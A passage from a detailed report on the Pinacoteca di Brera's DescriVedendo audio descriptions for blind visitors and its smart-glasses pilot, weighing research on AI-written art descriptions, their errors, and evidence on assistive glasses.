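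Giansante (2015), an American guide to writing recorded tours for blind visitors, notes that museum staff often ask how long each stop should be. Brera's texts are long but not unusual for this method. According to Agrotoday, the Naples tour, at the Sansevero Chapel, lasts 25 minutes, covers three sculptures and gives directions for moving around. Still, eleven minutes is a long time to stand in front of one picture, especially for older people, who are more likely to have low vision. Visitors who stop after the description will have heard the part the validators tested.

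### From the first text to the eighth

The dates support at most nine years of DescriVedendo at Brera, though press reports of the launch give ten. Agrotoday reports that ANS began working with the main museums of Milan and Lombardy in 2017, and the Caravaggio text dates from February 2018. The ten years may include Boneschi's earlier research or be a round number.

On 2 and 3 March 2018 the museum and ANS tried the method with the public. Pinacoteca di Brera's *Per una volta… prima immagina, poi guarda* (2018), a leaflet whose title means "for once, imagine first, then look", announced nine sessions of up to ten people each. Sighted and partially sighted visitors heard a description together before looking at the painting, much as the validators do. The leaflet presented slow words as a remedy for a society with too many fast images.

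On an older version of its page, the museum thanks sponsors for only five texts, on the Hayez, the Mantegna, the Raphael, the Caravaggio and the Carracci. The texts on the Tintoretto and the Piero probably came later. The museum keeps the Piero recording in a folder labelled May 2024, but the staff may have written the text well before uploading the audio.

The eighth text, on Ceruti's porter, received its certificate in April 2024, according to Pinacoteca di Brera's *Portarolo seduto con cesta a tracolla, uova e pollame* (2025). The credits on the museum's web page still list only seven texts. A reissue of the description, Pinacoteca di Brera's *Portarolo seduto con cesta a tracolla, uova e pollame* (2026), omits the words "Certificata DescriVedendo". The omission looks like a mistake, since the line now reads "validated and in the month of April 2024".

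All eight descriptions were therefore ready about two and a half years before the glasses arrived. Charities and volunteers paid for them. Branches of Lions Club International, a charitable association, supported six. The Borromeo and Duomo clubs supported the Hayez, the Mantegna and the Raphael, the Milano alla Scala club supported the Tintoretto, the Milano Host club supported the Piero, and five Milan clubs together supported the Ceruti. An organisation called Diadromi, percorsi senza confini supported the Caravaggio, and ANS donated the Carracci. The museum does not give the amounts, and it does not list Meta or EssilorLuxottica as a sponsor of the texts.

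Ferradini, the unpaid reader, came from the same Lions association. The Sansevero Chapel used an actor, Riccardo Mei. A trained voice may be easier to listen to for an hour, but the museum would need a separate test to find out, because the validators' questionnaire covers only the writing.

The guide is still only in Italian, but an English description of Hayez's *The Kiss* existed by 2022. Bartolini and Manfredi compared it with the Italian in *Combining Intersemiotic and Interlingual Translation in Training Programmes* (2022). In the Italian text the woman has long light brown hair gathered in a soft style, while in the English her hair is brown and "parted in the middle". They conclude that the English wording follows the painting more closely than it follows the Italian text. This may well make the description better, but Italian validators did not test the English wording, and a full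 English guide would need its own validators.

### Neutral or evocative?

Validators were instructed to set meaning aside, but the finished texts still contain some interpretation. In the description of the *Supper at Emmaus*, one disciple makes a gesture of "revelation and surprise", the servant looks down "as if she were absent", and the figures seem to emerge from a "dark and inscrutable" background. The Ceruti text says the boy looks sad and tired. The Caravaggio text refers to the painter's "usual, extreme realism" in brackets, perhaps because an editor doubted the phrase belonged there.

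Bartolini describes a lively, continuing debate over how much a describer should interpret. She cites the American describer Joel Snyder, who calls museum description "a type of poetry". DescriVedendo is closer to Snyder's view than its technical vocabulary suggests. Design for All says the method uses "the power of evocative language", and validators score each text on how well it calls up images.

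The argument for restraint is that a sighted visitor can decide whether the servant looks absent, tired or merely busy with the plate, while a blind visitor who hears "absent" has nothing else to judge by. The argument against it is that sighted people see an amazed man immediately, without deducing his amazement from a wrinkled forehead. A text that lists only muscles and angles makes the listener slowly work out what the painter meant to be recognized instantly, and it may leave out what makes the picture worth describing.

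The *Supper at Emmaus* text handles this best with the disciple in profile. It names his amazement and cites his forehead, the head pushed forward and the hands on the table as evidence, so a listener can disagree with the interpretation. The evidence is thinner for the servant, whose lowered gaze could mean many things, and the writers might have done better to describe the gaze without interpreting it.

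Bartolini and Manfredi suggest that a description's style should depend on its purpose. An objective style suits a text that mainly informs, while a text meant to stir a response can be more subjective. They quote a description from the Museum of Modern Art in New York that invites listeners to imagine running their hands over the "knobbly surface" of a Jackson Pollock. By this rule, Brera might keep its current style for the Mantegna, where the body's position is hard to grasp, and use a warmer one for *The Kiss*.

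Italian museums tend to prefer the objective style. Bartolini (2023) surveyed 14 museums for *Cultural accessibility strategies and museum AD in Italy*, and seven of them offered audio description. Three museums said they preferred an objective approach to a subjective one, and four said they partly did. Five involved blind or partially sighted consultants, and five involved their own education departments. Brera's sharing of the work with ANS does not look unusual among these museums, though the sample is very small.

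A French research project, Inclusive Museum Guide, deals with subjectivity differently. Its charter explains how a group described the Bayeux Tapestry, the eleventh-century embroidery of the Norman conquest of England. Each member wrote a brief personal impression of a scene, and the group then wrote a detailed description together. For one scene, listeners hear a short description by a woman called Hannah, then the group's. Listeners can more easily disregard an impression from a named person than the same impression in an anonymous text. Brera's validators also influence the wording, but listeners hear a single voice that sounds like the museum's.

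The fixed order also means that listeners can't choose what to attend to first. A sighted visitor can look at the jug, jump to a face and return to the jug. At Brera, the listener hears about the table and two disciples before reaching Jesus, whom most people would look at first. But listeners avoid the risk of missing something, and they always know how each new detail relates to what they have already heard. Visitors who want to set their own order can touch one of the museum's few tactile reliefs or ask a guide questions on one of its live DescriVedendo tours.

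The museum could give listeners more freedom by splitting the recordings by grid sector, since every part of the text names the sectors it describes. Visitors could then press 5 on a keypad to hear about Jesus, or 9 for the corner with the second disciple. Figures that span two sectors would cause some repetition, and first-time listeners would still need the summary.

The decision to mention colour is the hardest to assess when the listener has never seen. The *Supper at Emmaus* text mentions brown tunics, a cream-coloured drape, dark green clothes and a white cloth. Partially sighted visitors can use these words directly. Someone who sees only large areas of colour, for example, can find the white tablecloth and work out the sectors from there. People who lost their sight later in life can remember the colours.

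The word "brown" means something to a listener born blind, even though it recalls no sensation. People learn a lot about colour from conversation and reading, such as which things are usually brown, what brown clothes suggest and which colours people find loud or dull. Leaving colour out would also deny blind visitors something that other visitors in the gallery are talking about. Georgina Kleege, a blind American writer, objects to museum description guidelines that rest on a narrow idea of what blind people can conceive.

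Writers can still make colour descriptions more informative by comparing one part of a picture with another. The Ceruti text does this in most of its roughly 110 words on colour: the shirt is a duller white than the eggs and the hen's feathers, the wicker baskets shine a little more than the stones, and the red combs and wattles of the poultry stand out against everything else. A listener who has never seen red still learns that one small area near the left edge, between sectors 4 and 7, is much more vivid than the rest of the picture.

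## Could AI write the descriptions instead?

Brera has certified descriptions of eight paintings, and its online collection has 684 records. Crespi would like the AI to cover every painting in the museum. An AI model can draft a description in under a minute, but the eight certified ones took about six years. At that pace, the remaining 676 would take about five centuries. The availability of sponsors and volunteers probably limited the pace more than the writing did, but even at ten times the speed, the last text would be finished in the late 2070s.

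According to Milano Post, Crespi called educating the AI the hardest part of the project. He may have meant supplying such texts, because Perna writes that the AI itself only recognises the paintings. The glasses could probably learn to identify the whole collection within weeks, but in front of a Bellini they could only confirm the title. Recognising every painting would help blind visitors only if people or an AI model wrote 676 more descriptions.

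### Three experiments with AI descriptions of art

The cheapest method is to send a photograph of each work to a commercial AI model and have a synthetic voice read out the reply, as Nagarajan did in *CANVAS* (2026). In November 2025, Nagarajan had Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each describe the same 50 works, most of them very famous. He prompted them for two or three vivid sentences on colours, textures, mood and atmosphere, in no more than 90 words. The 150 narrated descriptions cost $5.10, or about 3.4 cents each. At that price, Brera could have a short description of every record in its online collection for about $23.

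No blind or partially sighted person took part, and nobody checked the descriptions for accuracy. Nagarajan scored them by computer, mainly with Flesch Reading Ease, a formula for English prose in which a higher score means easier text:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Gemini averaged 19 words a sentence and scored 49.95. GPT-5 Mini averaged 28 words a sentence but used shorter words, and scored 49.47. The two are about equally easy by this formula, but listeners can't glance back at the start of a sentence, so they would probably find the 28-word sentences harder. The score also doesn't measure accuracy, so swapping "left" and "right" throughout a description would not change it.

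Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *A Pilot Study on Curator-Guided Multilingual Art Description*, involved curators from the start. They wanted a vision-language model that could describe art in German, Romanian and Serbian and was small enough to run on a museum's own computers. Curators wrote sample descriptions to show the structure and level of detail they wanted, beginning with the overall layout. A larger commercial model, GPT-4o mini, then generated descriptions of 765 artworks in each language, based on the samples. The researchers trained the small model on 553 of these texts and tested it on the other 212, which covered styles absent from the training data.

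The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a separate add-on for each language works better than one shared by Romanian, German and Serbian. Two blind or partially sighted Romanians compared descriptions from the two versions for 25 artworks. The researchers used these ratings to choose AI judges, which then scored the German and Serbian texts. The best judges matched the two people's ratings up to 85% of the time on composition and colour, but less often on vividness and emotion. These judges scored the separate add-ons higher for composition in both German and Serbian.

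Two raters can't establish that blind visitors would find the texts useful, and Tsangko and colleagues present the ratings only as a way to calibrate the judges. Because an AI model wrote the training texts, many of the other scores measure how closely a small model copies a larger one. The method would still suit Brera, which already has eight certified texts to use as samples, while few museums have any.

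Blind people had a larger part in the third experiment. For *ArtInsight*, Chheda-Kothary, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built a phone app that describes children's drawings to blind or partially sighted relatives. Four parents and a grandmother tried it with their children, who brought their own pictures, and compared it with Be My AI, the automatic describer in the Be My Eyes app. The adults rated the new app's longer descriptions more useful (4.7 out of 5, against 3.6) and about equally accurate (4.0, against 3.8).

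These are ratings of perceived accuracy by people who could see little or nothing of the drawings. The children who made the drawings knew more about them. Neither app recognised that one girl had drawn a ferret, and neither mentioned the shading that another girl had spent some time on in her drawing of hair. A family can correct such errors on the spot because the artist is present, but the artists at Brera died more than a century ago, so the museum's curators have to correct the descriptions.

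To choose a model for the app, the team had four models describe 30 children's artworks and used GPT-4o to score the descriptions. GPT-4o came first with 15.7 points out of 16. This result is less convincing because GPT-4o scored its own descriptions, although people spot-checked some of the scores.

### Saying where things are

A blind listener needs to know where each thing in a picture is, but AI models often leave this out, and so do curators. Doore, Istrati and colleagues (2024), in *Images, Words, and Imagination*, found that descriptions written for blind people at the Museum of Contemporary Art in Chicago did not explicitly give the spatial information a listener needs to form a mental map of the work.

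They then tested what such listeners prefer. Eleven legally blind adults read three texts about each of five works: a one-sentence overview, the curators' longer description, and a new one that covered only positions, sizes and relationships. Nobody preferred the overview. The spatial text won for only two works, with six of the eleven votes each time, though the researchers had expected it to do best. The curators' text won the other three easily, one of them unanimously. Yet the people who preferred the curators' text wanted to know where things were as well as what the picture was like, and they commented on spatial information more than twice as often as those who preferred the spatial text.

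Older AI models could not supply either. One captioning program that Doore and colleagues tested described Veronese's *Coronation of the Virgin* as "A painting of three people sitting on a couch." GPT-4 did far better, describing a portrait by Kerry James Marshall in seven fluent sentences with only small errors, such as mistaking part of the painter's coat for a scarf. But when the researchers asked it to focus on space, it produced 19 sentences, many of them so general that they would fit almost any painting.

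Those results are almost three years old, and *CANVAS* tested newer models. All 150 descriptions named a colour, but only 16% to 18% contained an explicit layout word such as "left", "centre" or "foreground". The prompt asked for colour and mood but not layout, so this is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Even so, GPT-5 Mini correctly placed Eden on the left of Bosch's *Garden of Earthly Delights*. Nagarajan concludes that a museum has to request the layout explicitly and have a person check it.

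The prompt could take its wording from DescriVedendo and ask for the dimensions, a summary, the viewpoint and then the nine sectors in order, with the existing texts as examples. A current model would very probably follow this structure, but it is less certain to put everything in the right place. In the *Supper at Emmaus*, Jesus faces the viewer and raises his right hand, so the hand is on the left side of his body as the viewer sees it. The writer has to keep the figure's right and the viewer's right distinct in every sentence, and a sentence that confuses them still sounds normal.

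### Details that are not in the picture

An invented detail leaves the listener with something false, whereas an omission only leaves them with less information. Researchers call such invention hallucination, and *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) defines it broadly, as content that is inaccurate or "more specific than it should be" given the image. It includes objects that are not there, wrong counts and misread writing. A statement can count as invented even if it happens to be true. For example, saying that an ordinary tropical beach is in Thailand is a guess, but saying that a street is in Paris is justified if the Eiffel Tower stands in the background.

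Museums need a slightly different rule, which is that every claim in a description should be supported by either the image or the catalogue. Nobody can see from the canvas that Caravaggio painted the *Supper at Emmaus* while in hiding, but the museum's catalogue supports it. A description that named Ceruti's anonymous porter would break the rule, because his name is in neither the painting nor the catalogue.

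Famous paintings carry a particular risk, because a model may describe them from its training data instead of the image. In *CANVAS*, seven of the 150 descriptions identified the work or its subject in a way that suggested recognition, but the file names contained the titles, so the models may have used those instead. At Brera, a model describing Caravaggio's *Supper at Emmaus* could include food that appears only in his more lavish London version. A hurried editor would find this error harder to spot because the details would come from a real Caravaggio.

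Blind listeners often try to make sense of such errors instead of rejecting them. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2016) gave six blind Twitter users 14 posts with automatic captions and warned them that some captions would be wrong. Four were completely wrong. One post linked to an article asking why Italy was not kinder to gay people, with a picture of two copies of the statue of *David*, one with an arm around the other. The caption described a person with a tennis racquet. One man reasoned that the person was a female tennis player who might be gay.

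MacLeod and colleagues then varied the wording of captions in an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people. When a caption stressed that it might be wrong, people more often blamed the caption for a mismatch and less often imagined missing details to explain it. The captioning software was very poor by today's standards, but the finding is about how people respond to captions. Better software may even strengthen it, because people have more reason to trust a system that is usually right and are less likely to question its rare mistakes. Newer models' descriptions also rarely express doubt. In *CANVAS*, at most 10% of each model's descriptions contained a word such as "seems" or "appears".

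Experienced users have ways of catching AI's errors. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 blind people in the United States who regularly used AI to identify things. The participants tested the AI in places they already knew, felt or shook the object, asked someone sighted, or ran the same picture through a second app. One participant caught Be My AI listing brands of tequila that a familiar bar did not sell. Another knew from the feel of its wrapping that a package held corn on the cob.

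Most of these methods don't work for a painting, because visitors can't touch it, it makes no sound, and few people who have never seen it know what it should show. For this reason, one participant listed describing pictures among the tasks to avoid. A sighted companion or a certified recording can still help. A visitor who has just heard in the recording that Jesus sits on the far side of the table can reject an answer that puts him at the end. But the museum's other paintings have no recording to check against.

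The remaining option is to have software compare several AI answers automatically. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) reports a test with 15 blind and partially sighted people. When they could hear where several AI descriptions of one image differed, they identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims as with a single description, and 14 of the 15 preferred having the comparison. The method works only if the descriptions disagree, so it could miss a mistake that two models share because both reproduce details of the London *Supper* from their training data.

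### How reliable are current models?

None of the three art experiments used a model close to the best of late 2026. *CANVAS* used fast, inexpensive models from the previous year, the curators' pilot deliberately used a tiny one, and *ArtInsight* used GPT-4o. Their results therefore don't show what the best current models could do. Given a sharp museum photograph and a careful prompt, one of those models would probably write a fuller and more accurate description than any in these studies.

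The best evidence on the mistakes AI still makes comes from outside museums. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with these than with text.

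The exam probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they would on ordinary pictures, because a starting question stayed in only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam doesn't test describing paintings, but it does test skills that a description of the *Supper at Emmaus* depends on, such as counting, matching colours to objects and noticing what is absent.

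Errors also add up in a long text, even if a model is highly accurate on single questions. An 850-word description might make a hundred claims about what is in the picture and where. A model that got 99 in every 100 right would make about one mistake per painting, and almost 700 across the collection. Most would be trivial, such as a misjudged shade of brown. A few would put a person on the wrong side of the picture, and someone would have to compare every text with its painting to find these errors.

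### AI drafts with human checks

The museum could have an AI model write the first draft and leave the rest of the DescriVedendo process unchanged. A curator would compare the draft with the painting, ANS members would revise it, and validators would test it as they do now. Their test is as useful for AI text as for human text because it measures what readers picture from the words. Nagarajan recommends dividing the work this way, with light checks for most works and deeper editing for the most important or complex ones. Titles, dates and subjects would come from the museum's catalogue, so the model wouldn't have to guess them.

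The museum could generate four drafts of each description and have software mark the points where they differ, so that curators could check those first. According to Kelly and colleagues, the five best models succeeded on every group of related questions when they had up to four tries, so their errors on easy questions are largely inconsistent. Comparing drafts reveals such errors. Curators would still need to check the points on which all four drafts agreed.

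AI would save less than the price of its drafts suggests. Nagarajan estimates that human writing costs 25 cents a word and human narration $24.75 a minute. At those rates, a description as long as the Caravaggio one would cost about $360, and 676 of them would cost about $244,000. AI drafts would remove much of this cost but none of the validators' work. If five volunteers each spent 15 minutes on each of two drafts of every description, they would need 1,690 hours in total. *CANVAS* did not measure how long it takes to check a draft, so the total saving is unknown.

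Mistakes can also be harder to catch when editing a draft than when writing from scratch. Someone writing a description has to look at each part of the painting to know what to write. An editor with a fluent draft can read a sentence, glance at the canvas and see roughly what the sentence describes. Validators would not reliably catch the mistakes an editor misses. They would notice if a whole figure were in the wrong place, but a low-vision volunteer looking at a screen might miss an invented ring on a finger. The curator should therefore list what is in the painting before reading the draft, although this uses up some of the time saved.

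ANS helped to write the eight texts, so people with low vision had a say in what was worth mentioning. If a model makes those choices and ANS only corrects the result, its members have less influence, even when every sentence is accurate. The museum could preserve that influence by asking ANS to set the order and priorities for each kind of picture (a portrait, a crowded altarpiece, a still life) before a model writes the descriptions.

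These objections affect how the museum should check drafts more than whether it should use them. If a painting would otherwise wait decades for a description, a checked draft is clearly better than no description. The museum could start with texts of perhaps 150 words, which are quicker to check, and expand the ones visitors request most.

### Unchecked descriptions for everything else

A stronger proposal is to let the AI immediately describe any painting that lacks a certified text, without an editor. The argument for it is that sighted visitors can look at every work on the walls, while blind visitors can hear descriptions of only eight. A description that gets the subject, the figures and the main colours right but a sleeve wrong tells them far more than no description. That mistake also does little harm compared with an error about a medicine bottle, a risk blind people already choose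 to accept when they use AI description apps at home.

Some users want the AI to guess more than cautious designers allow. One father in the *ArtInsight* study heard his son's drawing of a dog described as a "creature". He said he would rather hear "dog", even with only a 50% chance of it being right. The app's designers had told the model to avoid assumptions, and he found the result less useful than Be My AI's "possibly a dog or a bear". Be My AI's wording also made the uncertainty clear, so it fits the advice of MacLeod and colleagues better than either a confident guess or a refusal to guess.

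The main objection is that visitors can't tell which part of an AI description is wrong, whether the errors make up a tenth of it or a hundredth. They also have less reason to be suspicious in a museum than at home, especially just after hearing a certified recording. An invented detail may become part of how someone remembers a painting for years. Each error does little harm, but it works against the purpose of the visit, which is to find out what the painting is like.

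There are also alternatives to AI besides leaving a picture undescribed. A companion or a Be My Eyes volunteer can describe it, though the quality varies. The museum could have a synthetic voice read the existing label, which at least gives the title, painter and subject correctly. Instant AI descriptions could also make it harder to raise money for certified ones, because a sponsor could reasonably ask what the extra few hundred dollars buys.

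On balance, the case for unchecked AI descriptions is good when a visitor asks for one and knows what it is. The museum should announce at the start that nobody has checked it, and mark any guesses. It should not publish the same text on its website beside the DescriVedendo descriptions, where it would look permanent and official. A text that thousands of people will hear is worth half an hour of a curator's time to check.

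### What this means for questions to Meta AI

Visitors to Brera can already hear unchecked AI descriptions by asking Meta AI about a painting. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) provides the most relevant evidence, from a two-week diary study of 20 blind and partially sighted people who used an AI app in daily life. The app's initial descriptions scored an average of 2.9 out of 3, but 22% of its answers to follow-up questions contained invented details.

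A plausible explanation for the gap is that a model can leave unclear details out of a general description, but not when a visitor asks about them. If a visitor asks what the servant in the *Supper at Emmaus* has on the plate, the model has to describe a small, dark area of the picture or answer that it can't identify it. Visitors at Brera start with a certified description, so nearly all their questions are about specific details, which are riskier for the model to answer. They are also likely to ask about things the recording left out, so they can't use it to check the answers.

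The share of answers with something invented in them could be higher or lower at Brera than the study's 22%, because the participants were expert users who mostly asked about everyday things, with a different app. Meta AI would have an advantage with famous paintings, because so much has been written about them, and a disadvantage with photographs taken from an awkward angle under gallery lights. At the study's rate, a visitor who asked five questions would get roughly one answer with something invented in it.

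Questions about what is visible are riskier than questions about history, and questions with a false premise are the riskiest, such as "What colour is the dog?" when the picture has no dog. Kelly and colleagues developed their exam from five kinds of everyday failure, including false premises. Sighted visitors rarely ask such questions about a painting in front of them, but a blind or partially sighted visitor who has misheard a recording easily might.

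The partners could remove much of the risk for the eight paintings. Once the glasses have recognised a work, the system could give Meta AI the museum's own high-resolution photograph and certified text in place of the visitor's snapshot. The assistant could then answer from the text when it covers the question, and otherwise tell the visitor that it is judging from the image.

The museum could also use the certified texts to measure how accurately the assistant answers questions. A member of staff could wear the glasses in front of each of the eight paintings and ask ten questions that the painting's text answers, such as how many people are at the table and which of them has his back turned. Collecting and marking the 80 answers would take an afternoon. If 15 or 20 were wrong, the museum would have good reason to warn visitors about errors when it hands them the glasses.

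## Is there evidence that the glasses help blind visitors?

The pilot's partners do not appear to have published any results yet. Searches in early December 2026, less than two months after the launch, found only news coverage from launch week, with no visitor numbers, user survey or evaluation plan. The museum may be collecting such data privately.

According to Milano Post, one user, Francesco, the official from the Istituto dei Ciechi, says in the launch video that he could listen on his own and at his own speed. His remark suggests that the system has worked for at least one person and that he valued this independence. It can't show how often visits go well, because the partners had no reason to feature someone who couldn't find the touch strip or gave up early. Francesco also works for a foundation that collaborated on the project, so he may have had more preparation than a member of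 the public who books a visit.

Visitors can also set their own pace by playing the museum's free recordings on a phone, so his remark, even taken at face value, describes a benefit that isn't unique to the glasses. Only someone who has tried both can judge what the glasses add.

The glasses could help blind visitors by freeing their hands, making them less dependent on a companion, or improving their understanding of the painting. Understanding comes mainly from the descriptions, which were online before the glasses arrived. The benefits of the glasses themselves are therefore limited to free hands, greater independence, and an easier way to start the right recording.

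### AI glasses in everyday life

In *What do Blind and Low-Vision People Really Want from Assistive Smart Devices?*, Gamage, Do and colleagues (2025) counted 646 studies of AI aids for blind people from a period of only two and a half years. They found almost no research on whether the tasks and devices matched users' needs and preferences.

*Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the field, includes a test of LifeInsight, a system that answers questions about the scene in front of its camera. Thirteen blind or partially sighted people each worked through six everyday scenarios, and 63 of the 78 attempts (81%) succeeded. The system was less useful when the camera missed part of the scene, had its view blocked, or captured a different object from the one the user was asking about. All three problems could occur at Brera, but the museum should see fewer failures because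 recognising one of eight known pictures is much easier than answering an open question.

The survey's entry on Meta's glasses for people with impaired vision is a commentary on what they might do rather than a test. Individual users have written about them. The Southeast ADA Center, an American disability information service, published a blind New Yorker's account of a walk home from Fifth Avenue. The glasses correctly named a street corner. When the writer asked whether a building was the Met, the assistant wrongly said no, but then identified it as the Metropolitan Museum of Art, also known as the Met. It also described the architecture and the hot dog carts outside. A tester for Consumer Reports could read street signs with the glasses, even from a moving car, but not a licence plate at the same distance, which may have been due to a rule in the software rather than a weakness of the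 camera.

Brera's partners didn't choose these writers, so their praise is stronger evidence than Francesco's. But people who dislike a gadget often stop using it without writing about it. The writer from New York was also walking with a friend, who could have caught a wrong answer from the glasses.

Larger comparisons do not isolate the effect of the glasses either. *WhatsAI* (2025), which presents a system for adding AI functions to Meta's glasses, cites a study in which AI tools helped people with impaired vision complete daily tasks, especially those involving text. That study compared using AI with not using it, so it can't show whether glasses are better than a phone running the same model. That comparison matters at Brera because the museum's phone app could already recognise works of art.

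Clinical testing in Italian museums has yet to begin. At the Florence retina congress in December 2026, doctors announced that a project called InSight would test smart glasses from 2027 with a first group of 35 low-vision patients at La Specola, a natural history museum in the city, according to IMG Press' *Malattie della retina, la svolta degli occhiali smart per chi non vede* (2026). La Specola is known for its anatomical waxes and also has many stuffed animals, so even a good result there would apply only loosely to paintings.

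The congress president, Stanislao Rizzo, argued that in advanced retinal disease the clinical aim shifts from how much patients can see to how fully they can live and take part. By that standard, it makes sense for doctors to test the glasses in a museum. Rizzo also thinks that ordinary-looking frames remove the stigma of bulky aids, particularly for younger people. This may matter to partially sighted visitors who don't carry a cane and would rather not explain their sight loss to others.

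### Free hands

A hands-free device is useful even on an accompanied visit. A blind visitor walking through Brera with a cane in one hand and a companion's elbow in the other has no hand left for a phone. The companion could hold the phone, but would then control when the description starts and stops.

The closest evidence comes from Miraikan, a science museum in Tokyo. In *Direct or Immersive?*, Wang, Kayukawa and colleagues (2024) asked seven totally blind white-cane users to try two guides. With both, they wore open-ear headphones and an iPhone around the neck with its camera facing forwards. One guide had buttons for moving through the description chapter by chapter, and the other began to play as soon as the visitor reached an exhibit. Four people tried the guide with buttons first, and three tried the automatic one first.

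Four of the seven participants found the repeated button presses slow and cumbersome. One said she had a cane in one hand and the phone in the other, but also wanted to touch the exhibits. After each tour, the researchers asked the participants to describe each exhibit in a sentence, in the right order. The seven got 27 out of 28 right with automatic playback and 23 out of 28 with the buttons.

This difference doesn't show that free hands improve memory, because the automatic guide had an expressive human narrator and background sounds, while the phone's monotone synthetic voice read the other texts. All seven listeners sped that voice up. The guides also covered different exhibitions, one on cell biology and the other on the global environment. Participants gave both guides a median ease-of-use rating of 7 out of 7.

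Automatic playback also made three people feel rushed, and six wanted to replay parts they had missed. At Brera, a touch starts the recording and visitors can pause it with the phone. This avoids most of the problem but brings back the need for a phone. Voice commands, which one of the Tokyo visitors suggested, would be better for someone with both hands full.

The Tokyo study also suggests a cheap alternative to the glasses. Its hands-free camera was an ordinary phone in a hanging case. Brera could lend visitors a neck pouch and a pair of open-ear headphones, and let the Grande Brera app identify the paintings. The glasses would still be easier to aim, because their camera moves with the head. *WhatsAI* explains that blind people can feel which way their head is turned, so they can aim without seeing a screen. They can also tilt their head up towards a high Tintoretto far more easily than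 they can tilt their chest. This advantage is real, but smaller than the one the glasses have over a phone held in the hand.

### Visiting without a companion

Blind people often visit art museums on specialised tours, with a guide or sighted companion who leads the way and describes the art, according to *Understanding Visual Arts Experiences of Blind People* (2023). In *The Present and Future of Museum Accessibility for People with Visual Impairments*, Asakawa, Guerreiro and colleagues surveyed 19 people with impaired vision about museums and wrote that their visits still depended on family, friends or staff.

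The same researchers then built a system to reduce this dependence and tried it at the Andy Warhol Museum in Pittsburgh. *An Independent and Interactive Museum Experience for Blind People* (Asakawa, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how they installed 28 Bluetooth beacons, which are small radio transmitters, on one floor. A phone used the strength of the beacons' signals to work out its position, with an average error of 1.5 metres. It also estimated which way the visitor was facing to within about 12 degrees. The phone gave spoken directions along a route, and when the visitor turned towards a nearby work, it stopped the directions and began the description.

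Nine blind people followed one route past eight works and another past seven. Nobody got lost, and participants spent 65% to 75% of their time on the art rather than on finding it. The system failed to announce a work 9 times out of 135, mostly near corners, where people had turned slightly too early. Participants rated their satisfaction 4.94 out of 5 and their willingness to visit a museum alone with such an app 4.78.

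These are excellent results, but the people who built the system also ran the test, and all nine participants had used an iPhone for at least three years. Participants who said they would visit a museum alone may also not do so.

The beacons let the Warhol visitors visit independently, but the reports on Sensing Art mention nothing equivalent. The glasses can recognise the Piero once the visitor is standing in front of it, but that doesn't help the visitor get there from the Tintoretto. *Enhancing Blind Visitor’s Autonomy in a Science Museum* (Kayukawa, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that solved this problem by leading blind people around a museum during opening hours. The visitors explored safely and at their own pace, and could call staff from a phone. The best evidence for independent visits therefore comes from systems that guide people to the exhibits. The Brera glasses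 do this only through short audio tracks.

Good spoken directions can be hard to follow even over short distances. The exhibits in the Tokyo study were only about four metres apart, yet five of the seven participants needed help with turn-by-turn instructions. Only one needed help with the other guide, which played a soft bell that seemed to come from the next exhibit. Participants also walked faster towards the bell, averaging 4.2 seconds per metre instead of 6.1. Ray-Ban Meta glasses have a speaker near each ear and could probably produce a similar effect, but the system would need to know where the visitor was.

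Visitors can also have some independence without going alone. The Warhol participants liked the idea of visiting with sighted friends while enjoying the art at their own pace. With Sensing Art, a companion can already lead the visitor to the Caravaggio and then look at something else during its three recordings, which last eleven minutes in total. A phone would also allow this, provided the visitor could start the right recording without help.

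### Understanding the painting

None of these studies measured whether camera glasses help a blind person understand a painting. The best evidence on understanding at Brera comes from the DescriVedendo validators, who tested the texts. That evidence applies equally to someone who hears the recording on a phone or at home.

But a good description helps only the visitors who play it, and the glasses spare visitors the search for the right track. If that search makes some people stop after three paintings, and the glasses keep them going through all eight, they will learn much more about the collection from the same descriptions. This is probably the best argument for the glasses. The museum could test it by counting how many recordings people finish with each device.

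Being in front of the work also matters to many visitors. *Understanding Visual Arts Experiences of Blind People* describes social and emotional effects that come only from being in a room with the art and other visitors. The Warhol participants wanted to stand directly in front of each work, not just near it, and one asked for a visit "as normal as your experience would be". Someone who touches the glasses and hears the confirmation at least knows they are facing one of the eight works.

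Partially sighted visitors might learn more from a different kind of device. *The Evolving Landscape of Vision Rehabilitation* describes wearable magnifiers, available for about 30 years, which sharpen distance vision and in some cases improve contrast. An enlarged view of one face in the Piero might help a visitor with macular degeneration more than a second recording would. Ray-Ban Meta glasses can't show one because they have no screen, but a phone can. Ahmetovic, Bernareggi and Mascetti (2025) tried an augmented-reality museum app with ten low-vision people in real museums, on works including a medium-sized painting and a large tapestry.

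Blind people want more from art than a fixed tour. In *Unseen City Canvases*, Jiang, Lee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 blind and low-vision people about public art such as murals, mosaics and sculptures, using AI descriptions and live AI answers to prompt discussion. The participants wanted detailed descriptions of culturally significant works, and things to touch, hear or smell. They wanted both to plan visits from a database and to come across art by chance, through notifications as they passed it. They were generally positive about the AI descriptions and liked asking for more detail, but worried about errors, especially ones that distorted a work's cultural meaning.

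The Brera glasses meet the wish for detail very well, but they offer almost no chance discoveries because they have recordings for only eight works. The interviews were about outdoor art and imagined tools, so they are weak evidence of how people behave in a gallery. Still, the museum could ask every visitor returning the glasses which painting they would have liked to hear about next.

### A fair test at Brera

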